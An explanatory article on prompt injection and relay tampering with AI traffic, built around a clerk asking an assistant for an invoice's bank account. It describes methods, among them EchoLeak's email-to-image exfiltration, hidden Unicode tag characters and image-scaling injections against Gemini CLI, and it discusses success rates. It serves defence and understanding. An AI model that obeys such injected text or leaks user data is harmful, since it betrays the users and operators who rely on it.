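# Prompt injection and tampering with AI requests and responses

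## The path of a request and its answer

Prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that use language models, the programs behind chatbots and automated assistants. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or the company that operates the service. In tampering, someone who handles the traffic between a user and a model changes the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. Neither attack changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so users can get false information even from a model that is exactly as its developer released it.

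Companies now let language models read email, search document stores, write software and prepare payments, so a false sentence can lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong belief. Text can change in any component of such a product, not only in the model. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks and defences, describes a system built on a large language model (LLM) as a set of software components. Besides the model, these may include a user interface, databases, modules that process input and output, and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program calls another.

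### The invoice question and its four texts

Suppose a payments clerk at a manufacturing company has to pay a supplier. She asks the company's AI assistant which bank account invoice 4471 should be paid to. The assistant looks up the invoice and replies with an account number, but the account belongs to somebody else. Nothing in the wording of the reply shows the mistake.

An investigator who wanted to know what happened would compare four texts:

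- The *submitted request* is the message and settings as the caller sent them.
- The *received context* is the complete input that reached the model. "Context" means everything the model reads before it answers.
- The *produced response* is the text and tool calls as the model generated them. A tool call is a structured part of a response that tells software to run a named function, such as a database lookup, with given arguments.
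- The *delivered response* is the text and tool calls as the recipient, a person or a program, obtained them.

Who counts as the caller depends on which part of the path is being examined. Over the whole path, the caller is the clerk, and her submitted request is one sentence. If the company wants to check only what happens after a message leaves its software, the caller is its application, and the submitted request is everything the application sent.

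### From the question to the model's input

The clerk's sentence is a small part of the model's input. The application puts a system prompt before it, which contains the service operator's standing instructions (for instance, to answer only questions about supplier payments). The application also adds the earlier turns of the conversation, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and any documents it has retrieved, here perhaps the invoice and the supplier's entry in the accounts system.

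Long conversations cost money and may exceed the length a model can accept, so some applications shorten them before sending them. TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web applications, offers a component that estimates the conversation's length before each call to the model. If the estimate passes a limit, the component rewrites the messages that go to the provider, the company that runs the model. The stored transcript and the user's screen still contain every message. A clerk who scrolls up can therefore read a warning about a supplier's new bank details that the model never received in that form.

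The application may send the assembled request straight to the provider or to a relay, a service between the two that reads and forwards requests and responses. Relays are also called routers, gateways or proxies. Developers use them to manage access keys, switch between models, cut costs and keep a fallback for when one service fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relay handles a request. The relay checks who is calling, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, passes the answer back and records usage for billing.

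The amount of traffic that takes this route is hard to estimate. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a commercial relay. A custom address for the model service made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted either such an address or the user's own access key. But the survey counted applications with these settings, which gives little indication of how many requests pass through a relay. Its sample also came from a relay's own customers.

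Relays also alter requests for legitimate reasons. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, translates requests from OpenAI's message format into the formats of other models. OpenRouter's *Message Transforms* describes a feature that removes or truncates messages from the middle of a prompt until the prompt fits the model's length limit. The feature is on by default for models that can read at most 8,192 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. If the correct account number were in the middle of a long exchange, this feature could delete it with no attacker involved.

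The provider then converts the request into a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes a request as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for instructions on how the model should act, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. A template joins the messages and inserts control tokens that mark where each role begins or ends. These tokens differ between models, even between models trained from the same base. The model therefore receives instructions, questions and documents as one continuous text, which helps explain why models obey instructions hidden in documents.

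Providers also add text at this stage. When a request offers the model tools, Anthropic's API automatically adds a system prompt, which Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists as 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5 in the default setting. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that OpenAI inserts descriptions of the caller's functions into the system message, in a syntax it has trained the model on. The model can therefore receive different text from what the caller sent, even over a direct connection with no attacker.

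### From the model's output to the screen

The model generates its response token by token. If the model needs information, its response may contain a tool call instead of an answer. OpenAI describes five steps: the application sends a request with a list of available tools, receives a tool call, runs the corresponding code, sends a second request with the result, and receives a final answer or further tool calls. An agent is software that lets a model act by carrying out these calls.

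So one question from the clerk can cause several trips along the path. On the first, the model might return a call to fetch invoice 4471. The application fetches the invoice and sends its text back with the original question, and the model then writes an account number. A relay, if there is one, handles both trips, including the full text of the invoice. Some tools run outside the application. For example, Anthropic runs its web search on its own infrastructure and returns the results in the same response, so text from a web page can enter the context even though the caller's software never sent it.

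Luo and colleagues write a response as r = (x, c), where x is the prose a person reads and c is the part an agent executes. In the agents they study, the next action depends on c alone. If the company's assistant could also fill in a payment form, its prose might name the right account while its tool call contained a different one, and the form would be filled in with the account in the tool call.

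Some services also change responses on the way back to fix mistakes. Programs often ask models for answers in JSON, a text format for structured data, and models sometimes get the punctuation wrong. OpenRouter's *Response Healing* describes an optional repair service that adds missing brackets, deletes stray commas and removes any prose around the data. That prose is usually a polite opening phrase, but a model that had found two accounts for the supplier might put its warning there, and the service would remove it.

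### Why encryption does not prevent changes

This web traffic normally travels over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), lists three properties of a TLS channel: the client can verify the server's identity, only the two endpoints can see the data, and nobody can modify the data on the way without detection. These properties should hold even against an attacker who completely controls the network. However, the endpoints are only the client and server of one connection.

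A relay splits the path into two connections, one between the application and the relay and one between the relay and the provider. The relay is the server on the first and the client on the second, so it decrypts each message, holds it in readable form, and encrypts it again before sending it on. TLS protects the message on each connection but not while it is inside the relay.

Luo and colleagues contrast this with the classic man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder has to break the cipher, forge a certificate or hijack the route. A relay needs none of this because the user has entered its address in the settings and authorised it to read the traffic. The user has not authorised it to rewrite anything, but nothing in the connection prevents it from doing so. Encrypting everything from the application to the provider would hide fields that the relay needs, such as the name of the requested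 model. Signing selected parts of a message is one way around this.

Xie and colleagues precisely define the missing guarantee. Let b be the request the client submits, b′ the request the provider receives, r the response the provider returns, and r′ the response the client accepts. Forwarding is faithful if an attacker who controls the relay's host machine has only a negligible chance of causing b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r. The attacker may still make a request fail, but cannot get the client to accept an altered response as successful.

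The definition covers only the relay's part of the path. A provider that receives b unchanged still adds its own tool instructions, so the received context is longer than b′. The definition also requires exact equality, so a repaired bracket violates it just as a changed account number does. A difference between the two texts proves that something changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change did harm.

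The caller seldom has both texts to compare. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, point out that a relay's customers can inspect its responses and their own account records, but usually cannot see what it sends to the provider. Five of the 20 relays they tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could not tell from outside whether those relays had added text or counted tokens differently. When a request passes through several relays, the caller may not be able to tell which one caused a fault in the final answer.

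### Where attacks act

In some attacks, hostile content sits inside a request that nobody alters. The attacker writes an email, web page or invoice and waits for an application to pass it to the model. This is indirect prompt injection if the material contains text that the model follows as an instruction. A forged invoice that only states a false account number works without an instruction and is ordinary fraud, although it reaches the model in the same way. Every relay and connection may carry the material unchanged, so comparing what was sent with what arrived will not reveal the attack.

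An attacker can instead change the request on the way by rewriting text that somebody else wrote: the clerk's question, the operator's system prompt, or a stored record that the application is about to retrieve. The model then answers a question that the clerk did not ask, or answers her question from false data. Model substitution also changes the request. A relay that replaces the name of the requested model with that of a cheaper one has altered a setting, even if it leaves the message intact.

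Changes to the response come after the model has finished, so a sound response can be corrupted before delivery however good the model is. Luo and colleagues observe that alignment, the training that steers a model away from harmful output, constrains what the model generates, while the agent executes the response it receives.

Xie and colleagues classify a malicious relay's attacks by whether they act on the request or the response. In three of their four classes, the relay alters the response by rewriting a tool call, replacing a software package's name with that of a malicious lookalike, or making such changes only under chosen conditions so that test requests don't reveal them. In the fourth, the relay copies passwords and keys from the request without altering anything, so the theft leaves no trace in any of the four texts. None of the classes covers rewriting the request, but Wu and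 colleagues say a relay can also change the instructions and the model.

This scheme leaves out other causes of bad answers. An attacker who poisons training data changes the model itself, which may then give a false answer even when the request is clean and every intermediary handles it properly. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get output that the developer trained the model to withhold. Moia and colleagues note that the literature often uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the clerk is a victim and isn't trying to get around any rule. Models also misread tables and invent digits when there is no attack, and the user can't tell by looking whether a wrong account number came from the model or an attacker.

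### Where the account number could have changed

The clerk has her own question and the answer on her screen. Both are compatible with every entry below.

| Place on the path | What could have gone wrong | First text affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | A fraudster sent an invoice with a false account number, or an email with a hidden instruction to the model | Received context |
| Accounts system | Somebody overwrote the supplier's stored bank details | Received context |
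| Company's application, outward | Somebody edited the system prompt, a fault changed the invoice number in the question, or automatic shortening dropped the message with the correct account | Received context |
| Relay, outward | The relay altered the question or the retrieved invoice, or requested a weaker model that made an error | Received context; produced response if only the model changed |
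| Model | The model misread or invented digits, or poisoned training data had shaped its answer | Produced response |
| Relay, on the return | The relay replaced the number in the prose or in a tool call | Delivered response |
| Application and screen, on the return | A formatting fault or a malicious browser extension changed the number on display | Delivered response |

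## Instructions hidden in material the model reads

A fraudster who wants the clerk's company to pay the wrong account can send it an email containing a plausible invoice and an instruction telling the AI assistant to give the fraudster's account number to anyone who asks about invoice 4471. When the clerk asks her question, the assistant retrieves the email along with the genuine records. The instruction is now part of the received context, and the model may follow it.

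This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the assistant. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the conversation, usually to override the operator's system prompt. For example, a customer might try to make a shop's chatbot reveal its instructions or promise a discount. Both attacks exploit the same weakness in the model, but a direct attack is aimed at the operator, while an indirect one can also harm the person using the assistant in good faith.

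### Why models obey text in a document

The model receives a single sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The provider's software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the calculation again. Any token in the sequence can influence the result, and no step checks who wrote a passage or whether that person was entitled to give instructions.

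Developers train models to rank the instructions they read, with the system prompt above the user's message and both above retrieved material. They give the model conflicting instructions and reward it for following the one with the higher rank. The model learns a tendency to follow this ranking, which may be very strong, whereas an operating system denies access to a file whenever the permission is missing, however the request is worded. The control tokens that mark each role in the context don't guarantee that the model follows the ranking, because they are also just tokens whose effect is learned.

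A model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document, either, because much ordinary work consists of following such instructions. The clerk may ask the assistant to process a refund the way the supplier's letter sets out, and a programmer may ask an agent to install software by following its manual. Whether the model should follow a particular instruction depends on what the user wanted, who wrote the document and what following it would do. The model has to infer all of this from text, some of which the attacker wrote.

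### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares prompt injection with an older problem that most security staff know well. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless web application builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command. If that text contains characters that end the data field and begin a new command, the database carries out that command too. Prompt injection looks similar, since the application joins its own instructions to somebody else's text and the model acts on both.

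Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The application sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and supplies the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. Because the structure of the command is already fixed, the database treats the text as data whatever characters it contains. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that no such remedy is possible for language models, because they do not distinguish between data and instructions and only predict the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise some text, or mark other text as data, but these methods try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

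David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Here, the fraudster has no access to the supplier accounts, so he gets the payments assistant to use its own access for him. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

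His argument concerns current language models and does not rule out a future design that keeps the two kinds of text apart. He recommends using ordinary software around the model to enforce limits that the model itself cannot, an approach discussed later with other defences. His argument explains why developers report progress against prompt injection as a falling attack success rate, whereas a correctly parameterised query stops SQL injection for every input.

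The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and David C links it to a September post by the software developer Simon Willison. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) summarises the early research. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro described attacks that aimed to make a model carry out the attacker's task instead of its own, or to make it disclose its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form, in which hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its system's rules. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took about a decade of data leaks before safer defaults made it rare. David C warns that prompt injection could follow the same course if companies build models into most of their applications without planning for it.

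### Who can write into the context

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents. It counts malicious instructions in web pages, emails, documents and tool results as one mechanism when they all exploit the model's failure to separate instructions from data. For defenders, though, these entry points differ a good deal, mainly in who can write to them and how long the text stays there.

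Anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker who does so has to wait for an agent to visit it. Comment sections and product reviews shorten the wait because they let strangers place text on sites that people already visit and trust. Much of the text aimed at models sits in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

Email lets an attacker choose the victim. Most companies accept messages from strangers, and an assistant that searches a user's mailbox may retrieve a message the user has never opened.

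Shared documents often come from people with an interest in the outcome. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar real case, a personal website with a hidden instruction for AI systems to rate its owner "extremely qualified".

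Code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's files and history, contain manuals, comments and bug reports as well as code. In a public project, strangers can write many of these. A coding agent reads them to understand its task, and it can also edit files, install packages and run commands, so an injected sentence can make it run a command on the developer's machine. Some agents also load skill files, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. The agent is supposed to follow these, so an attacker who gets a developer to install a malicious skill file does not have to disguise its instructions as data.

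Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because users rarely see them. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a tool's supplier describes what the tool does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that a malicious MCP server can extract data by hiding instructions in these descriptions, while appearing legitimate to the agent. If an application passes a supplier's description to OpenAI as a function, the description becomes part of the system message even if the model never calls the tool. The model is trained to give the system message high priority.

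Some agents save notes from one conversation for use in later ones, which can make an attack last. Chu describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search could corrupt those notes and influence an unrelated session weeks later. MINJA, one of the attacks in Chu's survey, plants false memories using only queries to the agent. It reportedly got a malicious entry into memory in 98.2% of attempts, but that figure does not measure the share of later users whom the entry misled.

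Truong-Le and colleagues treat this gap between insertion and activation as a recurring feature of attacks on agents. The gap makes these attacks harder to investigate. If the clerk's assistant picked up a false account number from a web page in March and repeated it in May, the log of the May conversation would contain the stored note but not where it came from.

### EchoLeak, from an email to a leak

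In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software that can read a user's email and the files the user can access. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim's report. The attacker has no account at the target company and cannot use its Copilot, but can email an employee.

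1. The attacker sends an email with instructions phrased as a normal business request to the human recipient. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for prompt injection, and the wording got past it.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material, and both enter the context.
3. The model follows the instructions. It takes sensitive details from the context and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it failed to recognise one alternative way of writing them.
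4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically. To load an image, a program sends the image's address to a server, so the data leaves with the request. Copilot's page allowed images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside content on request, and this service passed the address on to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to click on anything. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee saw at most what looked like a broken image.

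The employee's submitted request was harmless. Of the four texts, the received context was the first to contain the attacker's words, and the produced response already contained the stolen data. Nobody altered a message in transit. The attacker needed the last two steps only to get data out of the company. Someone who wanted Copilot to give a false answer could have stopped after the model accepted the instructions, without having to defeat the link filter or the list of approved domains.

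*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on June 11. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from an AI product in commercial use, but the only known extraction was the researchers' own demonstration. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Copilot, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that case, too, an email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and write what it found into a link, in characters the user could not see. The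 user had to click the link, which EchoLeak did not require.

A related attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, would have been harder for a victim's employer to notice. It targeted Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. Visually hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that because the agent made the visit from OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have no record of the leak. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

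### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. To measure it, researchers need a realistic task, an attacker with a definite aim, and a way to check the outcome. AgentDojo, an influential test environment that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates an office suite, a messaging service, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent gets tools for using them and 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill.

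For each environment, the researchers also wrote attacker goals, such as sending money to a particular account. They placed the attacker's text in material the agent would read during its task, such as the bill. Pairing user tasks with attacker goals gives 629 security tests. After each run, ordinary program code, rather than a second language model, checks the simulated environment and the agent's output to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

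AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's specific goal. If the injected text confuses the agent so badly that it gives up, the attack has failed, though the user is no better off. The benchmark therefore also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, since an agent that did nothing would get a perfect security score.

Most of the attacker goals are actions, such as making a payment or sending a message. But in the clerk's case, the fraudster needs only a false sentence in the assistant's answer, because the clerk makes the payment herself. A model could do well on tests of forbidden actions and still be easier to mislead about a fact.

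The number of attempts matters as much as the definition of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Making many attempts is easy, since an attacker can send the same email to thousands of employees.

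Real attempts are not independent, and this can lower the figure. Suppose half of a company's systems resist every attack, and each attack has a 2% chance of success against the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts against a randomly chosen system succeed only 43% of the time, because repetition does not help against the first half. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures that show the same pattern, from a test of an older Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

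An adaptive attacker, who revises each attempt after seeing how the last one failed, moves the figure in the opposite direction. Whether real attackers can do this depends on what they can observe. Someone who emails a company's assistant usually cannot see its reply, but may be able to practise on their own copy of the same product.

### Success rates for models of 2026

The lowest failure rates come from developers' own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model failed to resist indirect prompt injection by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Averaged over queries, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Against direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, the model failed 0.01% of the time. OpenAI has also retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models had reached the top of the scale.

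OpenAI used the same GPT-Red approach to train the model's resistance, so the result shows that Astra is good at resisting the kind of attack it was trained against. It is weaker evidence about attackers who use different methods. Even at a success rate of 0.21%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This does not establish that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, a success rate of 2.3% per scenario would still produce no successes in 129 scenarios about one time in twenty. The Decoder also describes the near-immunity as applying in Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds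 a different product on the same model cannot assume it will get the same protection.

Opus 5 did let some attacks through in a broader test that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the test has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, and uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. For the preceding model, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

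The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 varies widely with the test. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, 14 times the rate in the broader test. Additional safeguards around the model reduced the coding rate to 2.09%.

| Model | Test | What one result covers | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
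| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection by OpenAI's automated attacker | One query, on average | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Whole set of scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 mixed scenarios, 1,130 attacks | 1 attempt; 15 attempts | 0.2%; 2.0% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 28 scenarios | 1 attempt; 15 attempts | 0.5%; 5.5% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 attempt, without and with safeguards | 7.03%; 2.09% | VentureBeat |
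| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks selected by Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% | The Decoder |

The rows cannot be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different attackers and tasks, and a rate per query is not comparable to a rate per scenario. Results for "100 attempts" can also measure different things. In one of its earlier browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported the share of individual attacks that succeeded, which was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could have been much higher.

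Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, and they consistently show that newer models are harder to hijack and that safeguards outside the model help further. This progress is consistent with David C's claim that developers could lower the risk but not remove it. Companies also keep older and cheaper models in service, which lack the newest models' resistance.

### Attempts on the open web

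In 2026, three teams looked for signs of how often people attempt these attacks, which laboratory rates do not measure. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most cases, so the count reflects copying more than independent invention.

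A large share of the instructions were not attacks on the reader. Some website owners wanted to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect automated visitors. Others wanted to improve their reputation or influence hiring software. Unit 42's article opens with a note asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. A search for text addressed to machines would also find that note, so someone would have to decide whether it is an attack.

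Google's security staff searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Most of the first matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection. The team therefore searched for known phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage looked out of place, and checked the results by hand. In an April 2026 post, the team describes pranks that change an assistant's tone, harmless requests to add context to a summary, and attempts to promote a business in AI search results. One site tried to send AI agents to a page that never finishes loading.

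A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and others told an agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Google judged both kinds of attack simple and thought the deletions were unlikely to succeed. It found few signs of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives only the percentage, so the increase in the number of pages could be small.

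In March 2026, Unit 42 reached the more alarming conclusion that attackers were actively using the technique. It described 12 cases and 22 methods of building or concealing the instructions. One pair of sites tried to make agents send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another tried to make them buy running shoes. The most elaborate case, a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that screen advertisements.

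Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an advertisement checker in actual use. It rated severity by the attacker's apparent intention, because it had little information about which attacks succeeded. A page that tells a model to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no system has ever obeyed it. The most common intention, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%.

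Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow instructions of the kind they had found. They ran 5,200 experiments with 13 models and four ways of presenting a web page. Some smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. They complied less often when the page kept its structure, which gave them clues about what each passage was. These were controlled experiments, so they don't show how many real users the instructions have affected either.

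None of the three teams documents a victim who lost money or data. This is limited reassurance, because scans of public pages can find the instructions but can't show what agents did after reading them. The scans also miss email, private documents and most social media. A fraudster who wrote to one company about one invoice would not appear in any of these surveys. If the company's AI assistant then gave a clerk a false account number, the clerk would have no reason to report an attack until the real supplier asked for payment.

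## Inputs that people and models read differently

A clerk could carefully read an email that the assistant retrieved, see only an ordinary invoice, and miss an attack. Her mail program displays the message on a screen, while the model receives numbers computed from the underlying file, so an attacker can put an instruction or a false picture where only the model will receive it. Hidden text that reaches the model works like any other injected instruction.

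### Characters that a screen does not show

Computers store text as numbers, one for each character, according to a standard called Unicode. Some characters are invisible, such as the zero-width characters that control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. An old block of "tag" characters duplicates the English letters, digits and punctuation marks, and virtually no font displays it, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). An attacker can add a whole sentence in tag characters to an email without changing how the email looks.

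The difference arises in the tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens. A mail program doesn't display invisible characters, but a tokeniser often converts them like any others, so the model receives extra tokens along with the visible sentence. In a simplified example from *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a phrase of three tokens became five when zero-width characters replaced the spaces between its words.

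A model may not be able to read invisible characters in its input. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. The tests, which produced 8,308 answers, varied the encoding, how much the prompt explained about it, and whether the model could run Python code. With no explanation and no Python, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With Python alone, the rate was between 0% and 11%. When the prompt also explained the hidden characters, the highest rates were 98–100%, usually because the model wrote a short program to decode them.

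The low figures apply to an attacker who can only send an email and so has no control over the rest of the prompt. The high figures apply to one who can also supply an explanation, for instance in a tool description. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which their developers have since replaced.

Chat products differ in how well they filter out hidden text. The security company FireTail tested several in 2025, and Cybersecurity News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude removed tag characters effectively, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. FireTail told Google about the flaw that September. Google classed it as social engineering and left the responsibility with the user, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025). But social engineering normally means deceiving a person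 who has some chance of noticing, and here the user has nothing to notice. FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) describes a later test in which text hidden behind an emoji worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on the other four products.

The Claude models Graves tested were good at decoding tag characters when they had Python and an explanation, although FireTail had found Claude safe. The results probably differ because Graves used Anthropic's API, whereas the chat product cleans the text before the model receives it. If so, a company that builds its own assistant on the API would need its own filter.

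A program that lists each character's Unicode number will reveal any hidden characters in a message. Tag characters are fairly easy to remove, but zero-width characters are harder to filter because several Indian scripts and many compound emoji need them. Graves therefore recommends looking for the patterns that encode messages.

### Images that change when a service shrinks them

The clerk may upload a photograph of an invoice instead of text. Many services shrink large images before passing them to the model, calculating each pixel of the small image from a group of pixels in the large one. An attacker who knows how a service does this calculation can prepare an image whose content changes when the service shrinks it.

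Take a 6 × 6 piece of a greyscale image, where 0 is black and 255 is white. Every pixel is light grey except for two black ones:

```
200  200  200  200  200  200
200    0  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200    0  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
```

The service reduces the image to a third of its width and height, so each 3 × 3 block becomes one pixel. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies the middle pixel of each block and ignores the other eight:

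```
  0  200
200    0
```

Only two of the large image's 36 pixels are black, but those two make up half of the small image and form a diagonal stroke. Across a whole photograph, such strokes can form letters. If the service averaged each block instead, the two blocks with a black pixel would each have the value (8 × 200 + 0) / 9 ≈ 178, only slightly darker than 200, and the stroke would almost disappear.

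Other image-scaling methods are open to the same attack. Bicubic interpolation, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones and gives some of them more weight than others, so an attacker alters the pixels with the most weight. The methods differ between software libraries, so an image made for one service may not work on another.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks of this kind on AI products. The researchers uploaded a harmless-looking image to Google's Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that runs in a command window. The shrunken copy that the model received contained an instruction, and the model followed it by sending data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The agent did not ask for confirmation because its settings automatically approved every call to the connected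 tools. The researchers also succeeded against Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio and an AI agent product called Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the small one, so a user who checked the screen would not have seen what the model received.

The most direct check is to look at the shrunken image. Trail of Bits recommends that services show users a preview of what the model receives, or avoid shrinking images by limiting upload size.

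The attack succeeds more often when the image is shrunk further. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 images with words hidden in textured scenes such as foliage and woven cloth. They counted an attack as successful if a model reported the words in a smaller version of the image but not at 512 × 512 pixels. Across four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. The smallest size is a stress test, since an ordinary invoice would be illegible at 64 pixels across. The success criterion is based on what the model reported at full size, so it does not show that a person would have missed the words.

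These figures do not show that a tailored attack is weak, because Zhao and colleagues fixed their images in advance without knowing how each service resized them. Trail of Bits, by contrast, first worked out each product's resizing method. *Chameleon* (2025) claims 87–91% success for an attack that uses the model's replies to adapt the image, with roughly 12 to 16 queries.

A model can read hidden words in an image without acting on them. When Zhao and colleagues placed their images on web pages, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash reported a hidden instruction in about 68% of runs but took a relevant harmful action in 4%. With the comparison images, it took such an action in 2.33% of runs.

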